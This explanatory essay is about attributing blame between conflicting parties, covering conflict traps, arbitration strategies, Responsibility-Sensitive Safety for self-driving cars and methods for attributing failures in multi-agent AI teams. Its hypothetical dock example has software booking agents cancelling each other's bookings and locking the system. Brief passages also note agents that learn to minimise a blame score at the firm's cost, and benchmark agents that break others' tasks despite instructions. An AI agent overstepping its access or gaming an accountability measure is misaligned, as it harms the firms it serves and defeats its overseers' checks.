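| 4 | B | Hostile | Hostile | A: 53% |

From week 3 onwards neither agent learns anything, because a normal partner and a hostile one would now behave alike. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a *conflict trap*. For simplicity, they assume that the agent who opens never sees the reply, which they note makes little difference. Their assumption that agents care only about the current week matters more, because a more patient agent might risk acting peacefully for a week to find out what its partner is like.

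Whether the agents fall into the trap also depends on small differences in their initial trust. If they had started with a suspicion of 8%, A's suspicion would have risen to only 47% in week 2. A would then have opened week 3 peacefully, and B would probably have seen this and realised that A was normal.

### When both sides know about the mistake

The outcome changes if misperceptions are public. Suppose A can see that B's log shows a false cancellation. A then expects B to open week 2 with hostility and learns nothing from it, so A's suspicion stays at 10%. A opens week 3 peacefully, and B has a 95% chance of reading this correctly. Only a normal agent can produce a peaceful signal, so one correct reading clears A for good. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal parties eventually reach lasting peace in this way, however unlucky they are at the start.

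Misreading alone therefore does not explain a permanent conflict. The trap in the private case also requires A to misunderstand why B turned hostile.

### Short memories and recurring conflict

Permanent conflict is rare in history, and most feuds stop sooner or later. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, explain this by supposing that each side sees only the other's latest act and has no record of how the trouble began. An agent that sees a hostile act then has to ask how many chances the two sides have had to fall out by accident. If there have been n chances, each with a 5% risk, its suspicion is:

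0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ))

This gives a suspicion of 69% after one chance, 53% after two and 44% after three. The suspicion of the agent that opens week 4 is therefore below the 50% line, so it tries a peaceful act even if it has just seen a hostile one. Peace then lasts until the next misreading, and the agents make another fresh start in week 7. If nothing interrupted the conflict, suspicion after the latest hostile act in week 51 would be only 11%, barely above the starting figure. A checker who arrives late in a long feud should therefore infer little about either side's character from the fact that it is still fighting.

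Colombia is the main historical example. Its Liberal and Conservative parties fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. In 1948 an assassin killed the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, and mobs took to the streets of Bogotá. The Conservatives interpreted the unrest as a Liberal move against them, and a long civil war followed. It ended with a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Hard-liners helped to arrange the agreement, and they do not seem to have done so because their aims had softened. The pattern fits the model, but one country's history is not enough to establish that misperception caused the wars.

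More accurate observation does surprisingly little good in this version of the game. The table applies the payoffs above to two normal agents.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Weeks between fresh starts | Share of weeks that open with a hostile act |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 11 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 106 | 5.1% |

When misreadings are rare, a hostile signal is more convincing, so the agents take longer to forgive it. Fewer conflicts start, but each lasts longer. Reducing the initial suspicion helps more. If that suspicion were 4%, a single hostile signal would raise it to 45%, and the agent would still start the next week peacefully. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators should try to reduce mistrust and misperception together.

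They also suggest that a leader can break a cycle with an act that is hard to misread. At the 1995 Rugby World Cup, Nelson Mandela wore the jersey of the South African team, which many people associated with apartheid, and presented the trophy to its Afrikaner captain.

### Does blame fall on careless observation?

Under the definitions used so far, B initiated the conflict because it committed the first hostile act. But B believed it was responding to an attack, and it had weighed the evidence correctly, so it is odd to blame B as if it had attacked for gain.

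One legal approach to this is to ask whether the mistake was reasonable. Forbes, in the *Ottawa Law Review*, defines a non-negligent mistake as one that a reasonable person might make in the circumstances, and notes that a negligent mistake of fact is no defence in tort or criminal law. Under this test, B is to blame only if it observed carelessly.

The test gives sensible answers when B could have checked. After seeing the cancellation, B should have thought there was a 31% chance that it had misread a peaceful act. If a needless reply would cost the two firms 40, checking the dock's own server would save about 12 on average. B was careless if it could have checked for less than that and didn't.

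If B did check, or had no way to, neither party is to blame under the test, but somebody still has to bear the loss to A's firm. B's conduct is hard even to classify legally. Christopher (1994), in *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification*, asks whether people who reasonably but wrongly believe they are under attack are justified in using force or only excused. The common-law approach relies on reasonable appearances, as the court did in *Gleghorn*, so the force can be justified. Under the objective theory, only a real attack justifies force, so people who are mistaken are at most excused.

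Whether B's reply was justified or only excused decides whether A may defend itself. If it was justified, A would have to put up with it despite having done nothing wrong, so it seems fairer to give B only an excuse. The legal philosopher Segev proposes a separate, subjective kind of moral justification, an idea Levenbook praises in *Mistake of Fact, Moral Justification, and Justificatory Defenses in Law* (2013). A checker could use this idea to find both that B acted properly on the evidence it had and that A did not deserve what B did.

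Looking only at the observer can also miss faults on the other side. A may have acted in a way that was easy to misread, such as by cancelling one of its own bookings under a reference number that looked like B's. Or the hostile act may have been real, but committed by somebody A failed to control. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) point out that their mathematics would be the same if nobody misread anything and 5% of a normal group's members were extremists, perhaps provocateurs who profit from conflict. In that case B saw correctly, and the blame belongs to the provocateur and possibly to A for poor supervision.

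B might also be at fault for keeping quiet. If misperceptions end in peace when they are public, a party that sees an attack should say what it saw before responding. Sending this message would take B almost no effort, and it is easier to prove that B carelessly failed to send it than that B read a log carelessly. However, a hostile B could send the same message as a pretext, so A would still have to decide whether to believe it.

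### When both sides feel the harder blow

Some misperceptions happen however careful people are. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started each exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The researchers told each person to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force still rose by an average of 38% per turn, and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. It rose significantly in all six pairs.

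To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people alone. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the right hand. They consistently pressed too hard. When they used a joystick to control the motor instead, they were much more accurate. Shergill and colleagues favour the explanation that the brain predicts the effects of its own movements and subtracts part of the expected sensation, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. Two children who each insist that the other hit harder could both be telling the truth about what they felt.

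Later work strongly supports the result for people tested alone. *Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction through structural and functional differences* (Wolpe, Ingram and colleagues, 2016) found that 315 of 322 adults pressed too hard. The average excess was 1.2 newtons when they pressed directly and 0.05 newtons when they used a slider. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) combined new and earlier data and found that the brain reduces the sensation in proportion to the force, rather than by a fixed amount.

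The evidence from pairs is much less clear. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) started the exchanges at forces from 2 to 10 newtons. In the 16 pairs separated by a curtain, people overshot small forces and undershot large ones, so the force settled at around 2 to 3 newtons. In another 15 pairs, who sat face to face, 22 of the 30 people pressed more gently than they had been pressed, and the force quickly died away.

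Takagi and colleagues argue that the original test of single people differs from the task for pairs, because people tested alone press on their own finger and feel the force in both hands, while people in pairs press on someone else's finger. *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* (2022) supports this objection. It reviews experiments in which self-made touch was weakened less, or not at all, when a person's hands were apart.

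Escalation is not inevitable outside the finger-pressing task either. In the 2024 study *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, partners chose how strong a blast of noise to give each other. They retaliated (each blast correlated with the next at 0.44), but the blasts did not get significantly stronger over time.

The 2003 experiment therefore shows that small forces can escalate between people who are trying to be fair, but it is weaker evidence about fights in general. Still, when each side says the other hit harder, neither is necessarily lying, and a measurement of the blows is better evidence for a checker than either account.

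### A ruling that both sides accept

If neither side can be sure what happened, a third party can decide for both of them. Evolutionary anthropologists turned this idea into a strategy called *arbitration tit for tat*, which adds an arbitrator to the standing rule. In their 2021 model, a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects and wrongly believes that it cooperated, while its partner sees the real act. As with B's faulty log, the two players sincerely disagree about what happened. Players choose their moves as in contrite tit for tat, but the arbitrator's rulings now help to set their standing:

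1. A player who sees an unjustified defection asks the arbitrator whether it happened.
2. If the arbitrator says yes, the defector falls into bad standing. If the arbitrator says no, the player who complained does.
3. Cooperating still restores a player's good standing, unless the arbitrator finds that the player has complained without cause.

Both players act on the ruling even if they think it is wrong. The table shows what happens when X defects by mistake in round 2 and Y complains. C means cooperate, D means defect, and X's move comes first in each pair.

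| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct ruling:** standing | good, good | good, good | bad, good | good, good |
| Moves | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, C |
| **Wrong ruling:** standing | good, good | good, good | good, bad | good, good |
| Moves | C, C | D, C | D, C | C, C |

Cooperation returns in round 4 whether the ruling is right or wrong, because both players know who has to make amends. But a wrong ruling is less fair. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 3, so that each gains 2 when both cooperate. After a correct ruling, X and Y each gain 2 in total over rounds 2 and 3. After a wrong one, X gains 6 and Y, the victim, loses 2, because Y cooperates in both rounds and X in neither.

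Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between accuracy and agreement in *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common*. Accurate rulings reduce misunderstandings, but even an inaccurate ruling gives both sides a public signal of what to expect from each other.

### How accurate the arbitrator must be

An arbitrator who is often wrong gives players a reason to stop complaining. Suppose errors are rare and Y has just seen X defect. If Y complains and the ruling is correct, Y defects against a cooperating X in the next round and earns 3. If the ruling is wrong, Y makes amends it does not owe and loses 1. If Y lets the matter pass, both cooperate and Y earns 2. When the arbitrator is right with probability a, complaining is worthwhile if

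3a − (1 − a) > 2, which means a > 75%.

For a benefit of cooperation b and a cost c, the threshold is b/(b + c). It rises with b, because Y then has more to lose from a wrong ruling. It falls as errors become more common.

The arbitrator must also deter players from defecting on purpose. If errors are rare and there is a 95% chance of another round, the arbitrator needs to be right only about 51% of the time. This rises to about 80% when errors are common. Even if half of all attempts to cooperate fail, an arbitrator who is right 90% of the time can keep deliberate defectors out.

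Rulings have to depend on what the players did. Tossing a coin never works, although it would produce a public ruling that both sides could follow. The coin would be right only half the time, so Y would expect to earn 1 by complaining and 2 by keeping quiet, and X would gain slightly by defecting on purpose.

When the arbitrator is accurate enough, the strategy resists players who always defect, always cooperate, ignore the arbitrator or complain without cause. It also resisted the best strategies a computer search found among those that use information from only one round. More complicated strategies might still beat it.

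Arbitration could also have prevented the conflict trap. Suppose B's suspicion of A is 69%, and B asks an arbitrator who is right 75% of the time. If the arbitrator says that A did not cancel anything, B's suspicion falls to 43%, which is low enough for B to open the next week peacefully. The arbitrator would need to be right more than about 69% of the time for this to work, since a less reliable ruling could not outweigh what B thinks it saw. If the arbitrator wrongly said that A had cancelled, B would turn hostile, but A would at least know why.

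### Why the losing accuser pays

The rule is harsh on Y when the arbitrator wrongly rejects an honest complaint, because Y loses its good standing. Without this penalty, players could gain from false accusations. Suppose X cooperated but Y complains anyway, and the arbitrator is right 75% of the time. A quarter of the time, the arbitrator wrongly condemns X, and Y gains 1 in the next round. If complaining carried no risk, Y would complain every round. Under the rule, Y loses 3 the other three quarters of the time, so a false accusation leaves Y worse off on average.

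A fee might also deter false complaints, but less harshly. If an unsuccessful complaint left both players in good standing but every complaint carried a fee between 0.25 and 0.75, honest complaints would still be worthwhile on average and false ones would not. This calculation covers only a single round, and the 2021 model does not include such a rule.

That model does include fees on top of the usual penalty. A fee of a tenth of the cost of cooperating makes little difference. A fee of half that cost raises the required accuracy to nearly 90%, because Y is more tempted to let the matter pass. Arbitration takes the least effort where people already know each other's affairs. Among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, for instance, a group talks through a quarrel over sharing food until its members agree.

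A checker may also know that somebody attacked B without knowing who. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a model with several possible attackers in which blaming the wrong one does more damage than failing to notice the attack. If C cancels B's bookings and B notices nothing, C has less to fear next time. If B blames A instead, C still has less to fear, but B also trusts future evidence against A less, which makes A bolder too. A checker who can't tell A from C may therefore do better not to name a culprit.

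### Biased arbitrators

An arbitrator can be accurate overall and still favour one side. In the 2021 model, people are either *central* or *peripheral* members of a group, and arbitrators are more likely to overlook a central member's mistaken defections. Peripheral members therefore earn less, but under a wide range of conditions they still do better cooperating with a central member under biased rulings than not dealing with that person. If central members have modestly more to offer, peripheral members even prefer them to partners who would get equal treatment.

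Biased arbitration can therefore last a long time, and the rulings are not necessarily fair just because the weaker party keeps accepting them. At the dock, a small firm that needs a large firm's business might put up with an arbitrator who favours the large firm.

*Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* used survey experiments to test arbitration experts around the world and found that even they tended to favour the party that had appointed them. Many arbitrations let each side appoint an arbitrator. If A's firm and B's firm each chose one, each arbitrator might simply side with the log of the firm that chose them, leaving the decision to whoever else sat on the panel. The firms would do better to agree on a single arbitrator before any quarrel begins, when neither knows whose log will be wrong.

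## Fixing each side's duties in advance, as in road traffic

After each quarrel, even an arbitrator whom both sides trust has to work out what each side should have done. Writing the duties down beforehand removes much of that work, because the arbitrator then only has to find out who failed to perform theirs.

Road traffic has the best-developed example of duties fixed in advance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. It aims for a self-driving car that never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot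 stop the others from hitting it.

The model turns five pieces of common sense into formulas:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

To find who is responsible for a collision, a checker calculates the safe distance between the two cars, finds the moment the situation became dangerous, and looks up the *proper response* each driver was then required to make. Any driver, whether a person or a program, who did not make that response is responsible.

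### The safe distance

The safe distance covers a bad case, though not the worst imaginable one. The front car brakes as hard as the rules allow. The rear car speeds up for the whole of its response time and then brakes only as hard as the rules demand. The gap is safe if the cars still do not touch:

safe gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car must brake by at least b_min, and the front car may brake by at most b_max. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

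Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 s and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less.

- During the response time the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m.
- The safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

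At 20 m/s, a car covers that gap in about 2.8 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that highway drivers often follow at less than 1.5 seconds, so these values would put many ordinary drivers in the wrong. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic scenes for testing, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and calculates a physical limit for comparison. If the rear driver in the example reacted instantly and braked as hard as the front car, almost any gap would be enough. A driver who follows at 40 m may therefore be able to stop in time, but has used up some of the margin required to allow for slow reactions and gentle braking.

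### When the driver who did the hitting is not at fault

Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways. The danger begins when one gap is already too small and the other becomes too small as well, and the proper response depends on which gap shrank last. If it was the lengthways gap, the rear driver must brake after the response time, and the front driver must not brake harder than the limit. If it was the sideways gap, neither driver may keep moving sideways towards the other car.

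Suppose a taxi is travelling at 20 m/s, and a van in the next lane is 30 m ahead at the same speed. The van swerves into the taxi's lane and slows down, and the taxi runs into the back of it. Under RSS, the van driver is responsible, although the usual rule of thumb blames the taxi driver for hitting someone from behind. The gap along the road was too short all along, but this did not matter while the vehicles were in separate lanes. The danger began when the van moved across, and the van driver should have stopped moving sideways. If the van had moved in 60 m ahead and only then braked, the taxi driver would have been responsible, because the van would have left enough room.

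The taxi driver can still share the blame. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules to types of crash listed by the US road safety agency. It says a driver in the taxi's position should make a minimal effort to escape the danger, for example by braking moderately. In the 2017 model, this duty applies whenever the driver can avoid the crash without breaking their other duties. A taxi driver who had time to brake but didn't would therefore share responsibility with the van driver.

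Much like a provoker, the van driver made harm more likely and left someone else to cause it. But cutting in too close is itself a breach, so a checker does not have to estimate how the taxi driver was likely to react, the way it had to with B's temper at the dock.

The right-of-way rules have an odder result when a car without priority pulls into a junction early enough for an oncoming car to stop, and the oncoming car hits it anyway. Mobileye blames only the oncoming car, though it concedes that most people would also put some blame on the driver who failed to give way. It argues that RSS must never clear a self-driving car that people would blame. That is a sensible policy for a company deciding how its own cars should behave. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) takes the same point of view, noting that the rules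 bind every vehicle but that its method controls only one. But an arbitrator has to judge both drivers, and shouldn't overlook one driver's breach just because the other could have avoided the collision.

### What the proof establishes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all drivers always make the proper response, no cars will collide. Two cars can't collide without first being in a dangerous situation. The safe distances are long enough that, if both drivers respond properly, the cars either return to a safe distance or stop closing in on each other before they touch. The same reasoning applies each time the situation becomes dangerous.

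It follows that when two cars collide in plain view, at least one driver failed to respond properly, so the checker can always blame someone. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) point out in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that any such scheme must never blame a driver who follows the rules and must blame at least one party for every accident. Rules that forbade nothing would meet only the first requirement.

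Roohi and colleagues also found a few inconsistencies when they restated the straight-road rules formally. The original proofs were done by hand, some only in outline, and at the time no automatic tool they knew of could check them. The 2017 formula also assumes that every car has access to the others' exact speeds at every moment, so their version allows for delayed observations.

The proof depends on the duties being compatible. Each driver can work out a response to every other car separately and then follow the strictest one. Suppose the rules also required a driver to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind. A driver with one car braking ahead and another approaching quickly from behind would have to brake and accelerate at once, and would be at fault either way.

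### Agreeing on the braking values

A regulator has to choose the numbers in the formula, and that choice can determine who is to blame. Suppose the regulator sets the limit on the front car's braking at 8 m/s², which makes the safe gap 56.5 m, and the rear car follows 57 m behind. The front car brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 20 m. The rear car has 77 m in which to stop but needs 81.5 m if it uses the full allowance, so it crashes. The front driver is responsible for braking too hard. If the regulator had set the limit at 10 m/s², the safe gap would have been 61.5 m and the rear driver would have been responsible for following too closely.

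Setting a very high limit would not solve the problem, because drivers would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in this example means keeping 81.5 m away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, and accept that these could differ for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads. *VLM-CASE* (2026) summarises a common criticism, made by Koopman and colleagues in 2019, that braking ability and road friction vary so much that fixed values will be either unsafe or overcautious. If rain cut the two braking figures from 4 and 8 to 3 and 6, the safe gap would rise to about 68 m, so a driver 60 m behind would be too close despite obeying the dry-road rule.

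### Accidents with nobody clearly responsible

Suppose a car follows a truck at a safe distance, and the truck swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car that it had hidden from view. The following driver has no room to swerve and hits the stationary car. The rules allowed the following driver to assume that the truck was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead of it. The truck driver broke that duty but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can blame the truck driver for an accident between two other cars. They still prove that no accidents happen if everyone complies, but the proof no longer guarantees that one of the drivers who collided is to blame.

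They could have closed this gap by requiring drivers to assume that something stationary is always hidden ahead. At 30 m/s, even a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² would then have to stay about 45 m back, which they consider incompatible with normal highway driving.

Hidden pedestrians cause a similar problem. A car passing parked vehicles might first detect a child when the car is only 30 cm short of the child's path. Mobileye calculates that guarding against this fully would mean driving at less than 1 m/s, because even at that speed a car needs more than 40 cm to stop. It therefore holds the pedestrian at fault, even a child chasing a ball, if the driver was travelling at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate after the pedestrian came into view, braked until the collision, and was on average slower than the pedestrian over that time. Otherwise the driver is at fault. Few people would blame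 the child in the ordinary sense. Failing to make a prescribed response is a reason to assign a loss to someone, but blame also depends on what that person could understand and control.

### How the model has fared

The engineers' association IEEE (2022) published a standard, IEEE 2846, that sets out which assumptions developers of automated vehicles must consider about other road users, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. A separate guide from 2024 describes how to find values for these assumptions, and an amendment followed in 2025. According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. Its stated scope is what drivers may expect of one another. It does not determine who is responsible for a crash, so regulators who want a rule for assigning blame still have to write one.

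RSS specifies how a driver should respond to a danger it has detected, but it leaves out perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead if it does not detect it. Sensors can fail, much as B's copy of the booking log did.

Researchers still use the model, sometimes outside road traffic. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) adapts the model's safe distance to aircraft flying in line through urban air corridors.

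The most direct test of RSS as a way to assign fault is Xiao, Yan and colleagues' (2026) *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained a simulated vehicle to cause crashes with a self-driving system, then replayed each crash with a reference driver in the system's place. If the reference driver avoided the collision, they held the system responsible. One reference driver was based on RSS, one on a model in a UN regulation and one on Japanese industry guidance.

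| Reference driver | Crashes attributed to the system, city streets | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | 88.7% | 57.5% |
| Japanese guidance | 79.7% | 52.0% |
| RSS | 97.1% | 70.7% |

On city streets, the system was judged responsible in 73.8% of crashes and not responsible in 2.2%, whichever of the three reference drivers was used. In the other 24%, the verdict depended on the reference driver. Xiao and colleagues suggest that roundabout crashes are harder to attribute because the reference drivers can only brake, which helps less when cars meet on a curve.

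The percentages describe crashes that the researchers set out to create, not ordinary traffic. The replay also keeps the attacking vehicle on its original path, although in the simulation that vehicle was reacting to the system it attacked. This resembles the mistake of removing a provocation while keeping the retaliation it prompted. If the system had braked earlier, the attacker might have changed course and hit it anyway.

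George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, criticise the basic idea. RSS counts every departure from the proper response against a driver, even one that helps other road users, and does not ask explicitly what the departure caused. They propose measuring how far one party reduces another's safe options:

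responsibility = (options left by the expected move − options left by the actual move) / options left by the expected move

The score can be negative. In one of their examples, two vehicles are on crossing paths. One vehicle scores 0.1 if it slows down, because it stays in the other's way, and −0.2 if it speeds up and clears the crossing. At the dock, if A was expected to book three of the six free slots, booking all six cut B's options from three to none, which scores 1. Booking four would have scored one third.

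This measure shares a weakness with the but-for test. When two vehicles both block a third and either alone would have been enough, each scores zero, as the two simultaneous lock commands did under that test. The measure also requires somebody to choose the expected move. George and colleagues call that an open challenge and suggest that the proper response in RSS could serve for cars. RSS could then set the standard, and the measure could show how much a departure from it mattered.

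### A proper response for the dock

The dock's owner could write a similar rule for A and B:

1. A dispute begins when an agent that needs a slot finds none free, or finds that the other agent has cancelled its bookings or locked it out.
2. The agent must then complain to the dock manager, and must leave the other firm's bookings and access alone.
3. The manager has two hours to answer. After that, the agent may take back any slots it has lost, but nothing more.
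4. An agent that does not follow this procedure answers for the harm it does to the other firm.

The original log contains no complaints, so it is easy to check.

| Step | What the agent faced | What it should have done | What it did | Harm to the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A faced no dispute | Nothing | Booked the last six slots | None counted |
| 2 | B found no free slot | Complain | Cancelled two bookings | 20 |
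| 3 | A had lost two bookings | Complain | Cancelled four bookings | 40 |
| 4 | B had lost four bookings | Complain | Locked the system | 100 |

B's firm owes 120 and A's firm owes 40, so B's firm pays 80. This is the same payment as when the checker judged every reply separately, but now nobody has to decide whether a reply was proportionate or keep a record of either agent's standing. Under this rule, if B's log showed a cancellation that A never made, B would complain, the manager would check the server, and neither firm would lose any bookings.

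So far the rule lets A take every free slot, so the owner could add a counterpart to the rule against cutting in, such as a duty to leave two slots free until the day before. A would then be in breach at step 1. B would still be in breach at step 2, because B could have complained, so both would be responsible for the loss of 20. Under RSS, two parties can be responsible, but RSS does not divide the loss between them. The firms would have to agree on a split or use a method such as the Shapley value.

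The firms would also have to agree on how many slots to leave, which matters here as much as the braking limit does on the road. Agreeing should be easier before either firm knows which of them will run short. After that, they could no longer argue over whether fairness applied to the free slots or to the whole week.

The dock rule gives a weaker guarantee than RSS. If both agents follow it, neither will lock the system, but only because the rule forbids it. Braking in time physically prevents a collision, whereas a complaint helps B only if the manager acts on it. If the manager is slow, B's goods stay on the truck, and B may do better by cancelling a booking and paying the 20. A penalty on top of the loss would make cancelling less tempting.

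Written duties may not be enough for software agents. In *ClashBench*, agents often made other tasks fail even when told to avoid affecting existing work. In a self-driving car, RSS limits the commands that the planning software may issue. The dock's booking system could likewise reject any attempt to cancel another firm's slot without the manager's approval.

### Conflicts that do not fit

Some disputes have nothing comparable to a safe distance. A husband and wife can't measure how much withdrawal or nagging is too much, and if they agreed on a limit, they would probably argue about whether one of them had crossed it. Before the 2008 war, Russia spent years issuing passports in Georgia's breakaway regions and training their forces, and there was no single day on which Georgia's situation became dangerous. Everyone knew when Nancy Pelosi's plane landed in Taiwan, but China thought her visit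 crossed a line and most Americans did not.

In other disputes the parties can identify the danger but have not agreed on a response. Egypt announced the closure of the Straits of Tiran, so its date was not in doubt. But Egypt and Israel disagreed about whether the closure was lawful, and they had no equivalent of a dock manager whose ruling both would accept.

Fixing duties in advance is harder still in an arms race, even though governments can count weapons and may agree on how many are too many. A driver who brakes properly will not hit the car in front, whatever the drivers behind or alongside do, provided the car in front stays within its own braking limit. A country that stops building weapons has no such protection if its rival continues. Before the two could agree that stopping was the proper response, each would need a way to check that the other had stopped too.

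## Measuring whether a blame checker can be trusted

Clear duties help only if the checker applies them correctly, and the parties will adapt to whatever the checker rewards. Before the dock's owner lets the checker suspend agents or charge their firms, the owner should test it on cases with known answers and work out what an agent could learn to do to avoid blame.

### Does better conduct earn less blame?

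*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lists properties that a method of dividing blame should have. The paper studies agents with a shared goal, so the total blame is the gap between what the agents achieved and the best they could have achieved together. The table compares four methods. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone while the others carried on as before. *Average participation*, the paper's own method, considers each possible group of agents, divides the group's possible improvement equally among the members who contribute to it, and averages over the groups.

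| Property | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the loss | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Total blame equals the loss | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |
| No group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made | No | No | No | No |
| Agents who contribute equally to the loss get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
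| An agent who made no difference gets none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame depends only on what an agent adds to each group, and rises with it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent never gets more blame for doing better, given what the others do | No | No | Yes | Weaker version |

The Shapley value's failure on the last property matters most for incentives. Suppose A and B work for the same firm for a week. A chooses a tight or a loose delivery schedule, and B's trucks arrive on time or late. The firm earns:

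| | B on time | B late |
|---|---|---|
| Tight schedule | 100 | 40 |
| Loose schedule | 70 | 60 |

If B is late and A chose the tight schedule, the firm falls 60 short of the best result, and the Shapley value assigns 10 of this to A and 50 to B. If A expected the delay and chose the loose schedule, the firm earns 20 more, but A's blame rises to 15 because the loose schedule also limits what B could have achieved by being punctual. An agent trained to keep its Shapley blame low would therefore choose the tight schedule, even though the firm then loses more from B's lateness. With two agents, the Banzhaf index gives the same figures.

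Marginal contribution and average participation both get the incentive right, since A's blame falls from 20 to 0 under the first and from about 17 to 7 under the second. But average participation then assigns only 17 of the 40 that the firm lost. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can simultaneously assign the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, spare agents who made no difference and never penalise an agent for doing better.

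Marginal contribution can also assign the wrong total blame when a result depends on several agents. In one simulation, four agents all make the wrong choice. If any one of them could have fixed the result alone, marginal contribution assigns each of them the whole loss, so the total blame is four times the loss. If two had to change together, it assigns no blame, while the Banzhaf index assigns a total of one and a half times the loss.

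These calculations assume that the checker has each agent's exact policy, or strategy. When it has only an estimate, treating that estimate as exact typically gives some agents too much blame, and the excess grows with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent the lowest blame that any plausible policy would support. They name this approach after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

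At the dock, A's causal share of the idle day was either half or nothing, and B's was either half or all, depending on what B would have done without A's cancellations. If the checker can't tell which, the cautious method gives A nothing and B half, so nobody is held responsible for the other half of the loss of 200. That protects the innocent, but if it happened often, agents would have less reason to behave well.

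Some measures also assign an agent less responsibility if it planned more than one wrong. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) describe an assassin who poisons a man's water and would have done so at the next opportunity if he had not already. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives him responsibility 1/2, because two of his choices would have to change to save the man, but would give him 1 if he had no backup plan. The 2022 methods ignore an agent's own backup plans, so he gets 1 either way. Without that correction, B could halve its responsibility for locking the booking system by scheduling a second lock command.

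Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a definition of causes meant to avoid the error of removing one party's act but keeping the other's response to it. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's water and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead, Halpern's definition counts both acts as causes of the death, while the new definition counts only the assassin's.

### How often models name the right agent

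Developers already use language models to find out why a team of AI agents failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents 184 failure logs from 127 such teams. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. A step is decisive if correcting it would have made the team succeed, and the experts chose the earliest when several qualified. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

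The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time.

Accuracy has improved since. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn the log into a graph showing which earlier steps each step relied on, and another to search the graph for the original error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the same 184 logs when the judge did not know the right answer to the team's task. The short logs have at most 10 steps and the long ones have up to 130.

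| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Opus-5, whole log (2026) | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
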